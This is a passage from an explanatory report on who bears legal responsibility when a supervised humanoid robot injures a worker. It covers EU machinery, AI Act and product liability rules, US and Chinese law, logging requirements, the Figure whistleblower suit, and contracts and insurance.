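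Some of the regulation's provisions suit humanoids poorly. The supervisory function may accept orders only when the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or on a screen. That makes sense for restarting a robot but, read literally, it would also block a remote stop when the camera fails. The regulation also requires a normal stop to end with the power to the motors off, which would make a standing two-legged robot fall. Where the work requires it, makers can add an operational stop that leaves the power on, as long as the control system monitors and maintains the stop. A humanoid could use this to balance between tasks, but it would still need the normal stop. These stopping rules don't apply to a machine's travelling function, so they may not cover a humanoid's legs while it walks. If current technology can't fully meet a requirement, the maker has to come as close to it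 as possible, and inspectors will have to decide how close is enough for balance.

The duties of a manufacturer can also fall on other companies. A company that builds robots for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so Tesla would have these duties if it put Optimus robots to work in its German factory. An integrator that joins robots, conveyors and sensors into one system can become the manufacturer of that system. A company can also become a manufacturer by making a substantial modification, which is a change that the original maker hadn't planned, that creates or increases a risk, and that requires new guards or extra measures to keep the machine stable. A software change can qualify. However, the regulation excludes household appliances covered by certain EU rules on electrical or radio equipment, so a home robot such as NEO may fall outside it.

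### How the 2026 amendments changed the AI Act

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI is Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act. Developers must design a high-risk AI system so that people can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, override its output, and halt it in a safe state. They must also help people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

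Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and inform workers before using the system in a workplace. An overloaded supervisor could argue that the organisation had not provided the necessary support.

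However, neither article will apply directly to a humanoid just because its safety depends on AI. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments for the AI and the machine, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

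The new requirements must reflect Article 14 of the AI Act and its rules on quality management, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They will also apply directly in Northern Ireland and cover the potential for human oversight, according to a memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. The Commission doesn't have to carry over Article 26. Makers will therefore have to design robots that a person can oversee, but this change doesn't oblige employers to give that person enough training, authority or time. General workplace safety law partly addresses this, because it already requires EU employers to assess risks and train their staff.

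The added requirements will cover only high-risk AI. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is both a safety component, or the machine itself, and legally required to be assessed by an outside body. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment when a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A model that detects people and triggers the stop might qualify, though it is unclear whether this wording covers a model that stops learning before sale. A model that only moves the arms might not qualify, especially if a conventional scanner protects people independently. The Digital Omnibus makes that exclusion less certain, because it treats any AI whose failure would endanger people as a safety component. The maker could still argue that its model doesn't require outside assessment.

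Article 26 would also apply from December 2027 if the warehouse used the robots' cameras to rate its staff, though only to that use. The AI Act treats systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk.

| EU rules | What they cover | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| New Product Liability Directive | Products that enter the market or service after the date shown | 9 December 2026 |
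| Machinery Regulation | Machines that enter the market from the date shown | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, including Articles 14 and 26 | Listed high-risk uses, such as rating workers | 2 December 2027 |
| AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | High-risk AI in machinery | By 2 August 2028 |

Whether the first two laws apply depends on when the particular robot entered the market, not on when it injured someone. A robot sold in November 2026 falls under the old rules on both safety and liability, even if the accident happens in 2029. One that first goes on sale on 15 December 2026 falls under the old safety rules but the new liability rules.

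### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, even if they took reasonable care. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive adapts the older rules to products with digital features. It takes effect through national laws, which member states have to pass by 9 December 2026.

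Software now explicitly counts as a product. The worker could therefore claim against the model supplier as well as the robot maker, if the model was defective and the maker had built it into the robot. He could also claim against the integrator if it had substantially modified the robot outside the maker's control.

An injured worker has to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Chambers' *Defective by Design* points out that manufacturers usually know far more about how their products work than the people they injure. The directive therefore allows a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets, once the worker has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible.

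If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the robot breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, such as the Machinery Regulation's requirement to detect people. Even with the evidence, a worker may find it excessively difficult to prove a case about a learned model because the case is so complex. The worker can then succeed by showing that a defect or its causal link to the injury is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

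Makers usually aren't liable for a defect that arose after the product left their control, but they are if it came from a software update they still controlled. A maker would therefore be responsible for an update that made the robot slower to react to people. When a defect and another person's mistake, such as a supervisor missing an alert, together cause an injury, the maker owes the worker full compensation and can only try to recover some of it from others afterwards. The worker may get less if he was careless himself.

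The directive doesn't cover the employer's decision to give one person 20 robots, so that part of the case depends on national law. In Germany, statutory accident insurance pays for treatment and part of the lost income, regardless of fault. The worker generally can't sue the employer unless the employer caused the injury deliberately, but the insurer can try to recover its costs from the robot maker. In 2022 the European Commission proposed rules to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

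### Workers' compensation and lawsuits in the United States

In the United States, workers' compensation would normally pay first. Nearly every state requires employers to have this insurance, which covers medical care and typically about two-thirds of lost wages without proof of fault. In return, workers usually can't sue their employer or a colleague for negligence. This protects the supervisor in the example, but only because she and the worker have the same employer. If she worked for a separate remote-support company, the worker could sue that company for her mistakes.

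An injured worker could sue the robot's manufacturer and the integrator. After a parts-retrieval robot killed Robert Williams at a Ford foundry in Michigan in 1979, his family sued the robot's manufacturer, and a jury awarded them $10 million.

American product liability is mostly state law. A product can be defective because one unit differs from its design, because the design is unreasonably dangerous, or because the warnings are inadequate. In many states, someone challenging a design must show that the maker could have used a reasonable, safer alternative. An injured worker might argue that the robot should have slowed down automatically beside racks. The maker might answer that this would have made it too slow to be useful, and both sides would bring experts.

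The supplier of a component, such as a model, generally isn't liable just because another company used it badly. The supplier can be liable if the component was defective or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the robot. Courts still disagree about when software counts as a product.

American workers don't have the EU directive's presumptions. But discovery rules give them broad access to a company's internal documents and staff, and a jury can award punitive damages in some cases. In many states the jury can also assign part of the fault to the employer, which reduces what the robot's maker has to pay, even though the worker can't collect that share from the employer. The maker therefore has a strong financial reason to prove that the supervisor was overloaded.

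No federal law deals specifically with humanoids. Regulators can fine an employer under its general duty to keep the workplace safe, but in 2025 the maximum fine for a serious violation was $16,550, far less than a serious injury might cost in court. In *4 Risks Supply Chain Leaders Can’t Ignore with Humanoid Robots*, the law firm Foley & Lardner lists the site operator, the manufacturer and the integrator as parties that might be accountable when a humanoid injures a worker. It doesn't say which of them would be, and advises companies to settle this in their contracts and policies before an accident.

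### Binding law and guidance in China

In China, general laws would decide this case, although the country has published a great deal about humanoids. Under the Civil Code, the worker can claim compensation for a defective product from either its producer or its seller. Producers must warn customers or recall a product if they discover a defect after sale, and can face punitive damages if they knowingly sell a defective product that causes death or serious injury. Work-injury insurance pays the worker without proof of fault, as in Germany and the United States. An employer that pays for harm caused by its staff can recover money from an employee only for deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence, which would protect a supervisor who missed one alert among many.

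The documents that mention humanoids by name are mostly guidance. In 2023, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published guidelines on developing the industry, which set production goals and called for better safety. In July 2024, five organisations in Shanghai, including the city's law society and an AI industry association, released governance guidelines for humanoids. These urge makers to protect human safety and dignity, set up risk warnings and emergency procedures, and train users. Ignoring them breaks no law, though a court might treat them as evidence of what a careful maker would do.

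In early 2026, a technical committee under the same ministry published a system of standards for humanoids and related robots, with a part on safety and ethics. The system is a plan for which standards to write and how they fit together, so it doesn't set a stopping distance or a limit on robots per supervisor. Mandatory Chinese national standards have the code GB, and recommended ones have the code GB/T. A recommended standard is binding only if a law or contract requires it, so buyers should check the code before treating a Chinese maker's claim of compliance as proof that it has met a legal duty. A Chinese maker that sells in Europe must also meet the EU's rules.

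### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person blamed is usually the one nearest to the failure and may have had little control over it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts blamed the operators, but an indicator light had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

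The death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, shows how the law can concentrate blame on the person supervising a machine. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and relied on her to intervene.

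The supervisor in the warehouse example is in a similar position. Her name is on the shift plan, and the unanswered alert is on her screen. The company could truthfully report that she failed to respond, without mentioning that it had given her 20 robots and a jammed tote to deal with. The injured worker could end up in the crumple zone too, if the company reports that he walked into the robot's path.

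Supporters of named supervisors argue, with good reason, that if nobody has a clear duty, the employer, integrator, maker and model supplier can each blame the others, and nobody feels obliged to act on a warning. Ships have captains for this reason. A named supervisor knows she must keep a damaged robot out of service, and her colleagues know whom to call.

But a captain can refuse to sail, whereas the supervisor in the example probably couldn't refuse a twentieth robot. Naming her as responsible is fair only for duties she has the time, information and authority to carry out. An employer could reasonably make her responsible for answering a request within two minutes or for checking a lane before she restarts a robot, but not for preventing a collision within four seconds while she was controlling another machine. She should also be able to pause robots when her queue gets too long, without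 losing pay.

### What the logs must record

Most of these disputes depend on what happened in a few seconds, so they can't be settled from memory. A complete record of the example might look like this.

| Time before the collision | Recorded event | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | The maker installs a new version of the model | Whether the robot's behaviour changed |
| 2 days | The director raises the lane's speed limit from 0.5 to 1 m/s | Whether the integrator's settings were still in use |
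| 35 s | The supervisor takes over another robot | Why she didn't respond |
| 4 s | The alert appears on her screen | How long she had |
| 1.8 s | A sensor detects the worker | Whether the robot could see him |
| 0.9 s | The safety controller orders a stop | Where the delay arose |

The robot took 0.9 seconds to turn a detection into a stop command, while the equivalent steps in the Siemens cell took less than 0.1 seconds. If this robot had been as quick and then stopped within a second, it would have come to rest more than half a metre from the worker. It would also have stopped in time at the original speed limit, even with the delay. The record therefore suggests that the maker and the employer's director are mainly responsible. An investigator who had only the line about the alert would probably have blamed the supervisor.

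For each command, a log should show who or what gave it, when, and whether the robot carried it out. It should identify the versions of the model, the safety software and the map. Sensor data should include the images the model actually received. The log should also store the model's output, because rerunning a model doesn't always produce the same movement. For each alert, it should record when the alert was sent, when it appeared on the screen and when somebody opened it. It should also record when each takeover started and ended, so that nobody confuses movements the supervisor controlled with those the software controlled.

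Supervisor workload is easy to leave out of the log because it isn't a property of the robot. The log should record how many robots the supervisor was overseeing, how many requests were waiting, what she was doing, and how long she had worked without a break. Employers could misuse these records to pressure staff, so they should agree with workers in advance on who may see the records and for what purpose.

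All the clocks used to timestamp the logs have to match. If the robot's clock and the one on the supervisor's computer differed by a second, and investigators didn't know which was ahead, they couldn't tell whether she had three seconds to respond or five. The logs also have to be hard to alter, since the companies that hold them may have to pay if the logs show they were at fault. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to collect evidence of changes to their software and to identify the safety-related software installed on them.

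The regulation also requires some of these records to be kept for set periods: five years from each software upload for logs of interventions and new safety software, and one year for data on the decisions of software-based safety systems. Both kinds of record exist only to prove compliance to national authorities, so an injured worker can't demand them under the regulation and would have to use the liability directive. That directive generally gives the worker three years to claim after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The decision data could therefore disappear two years before the deadline. An employer should copy and lock all the records as soon as a robot injures someone.

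### The lawsuit against Figure

A court needs internal emails, test reports and witnesses to establish what a robot's maker knew before an accident, because the robot's logs don't record this. A current American case shows what such evidence might include. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He alleges that the company had dismissed several of his concerns because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

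Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls* reports that Gruendel alleges he warned Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, and chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also claims that one robot malfunctioned and cut a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in a steel refrigerator door. He had prepared a safety plan for two prospective investors, and alleges that Figure "gutted" it in the month its funding round closed. He is seeking a jury trial and damages, including punitive damages.

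Figure says it dismissed the plaintiff for poor performance and that his allegations are false. Press coverage shows no ruling, settlement or trial since he filed the case, so his claims remain unproven. The case is about his dismissal, not an injury, so a verdict for either side wouldn't establish whether the robots are safe.

If the maker in the warehouse example had a similar warning on file, a dispute about a defect could become a claim that the company knowingly took a risk. Companies might respond by discouraging staff from putting concerns in writing. Recording each concern together with the answer is safer, because a company that investigated and fixed a problem can then prove that it did.

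### Contracts and insurance

Companies can divide the cost among themselves by contract, but a contract can't take away the worker's rights against a manufacturer under the EU directive. Commonly, one company agrees to cover another's losses, which is called an indemnity. Suppose the manufacturer indemnifies the warehouse but caps the amount at one year's fees of $100,000. If the warehouse were liable for $1 million in losses, it would have to cover the other $900,000 from its own funds or insurance.

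The contract should also give each company a duty it can carry out. In the warehouse example, it would name who may raise a speed limit, who approves a new model version, and how many robots the maker thinks one supervisor can safely oversee. It should require the maker to hand over readable logs within a fixed number of days of an injury. Foley & Lardner note that standard agreements often give vendors broad rights over data from their systems, and that few vendor contracts commit the supplier to response times that reflect the customer's real costs.

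The robot maker needs similar terms with the model supplier. The Digital Omnibus strengthened a rule requiring AI model suppliers to agree in writing to give developers of high-risk systems the information and technical access they need. But that rule is in Article 25 of the AI Act, which no longer applies directly to machinery and isn't on the list of articles the Commission has to carry over. A robot maker that wants the supplier to keep old versions of the model, or to help reproduce an accident, should therefore write that into the contract.

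Insurance usually comes in separate policies. The employer's policy covers its workers, the maker's covers defective products, and the integrator's covers mistakes in its professional work. An injury caused by a cyberattack may be uninsured, because many cyber policies exclude physical injuries and some liability policies exclude cyberattacks. Insurers also have little data on humanoid accidents to use in setting prices. A buyer should tell its insurer before removing a barrier or doubling the number of robots per supervisor, since either could change the risk the insurer agreed to cover.
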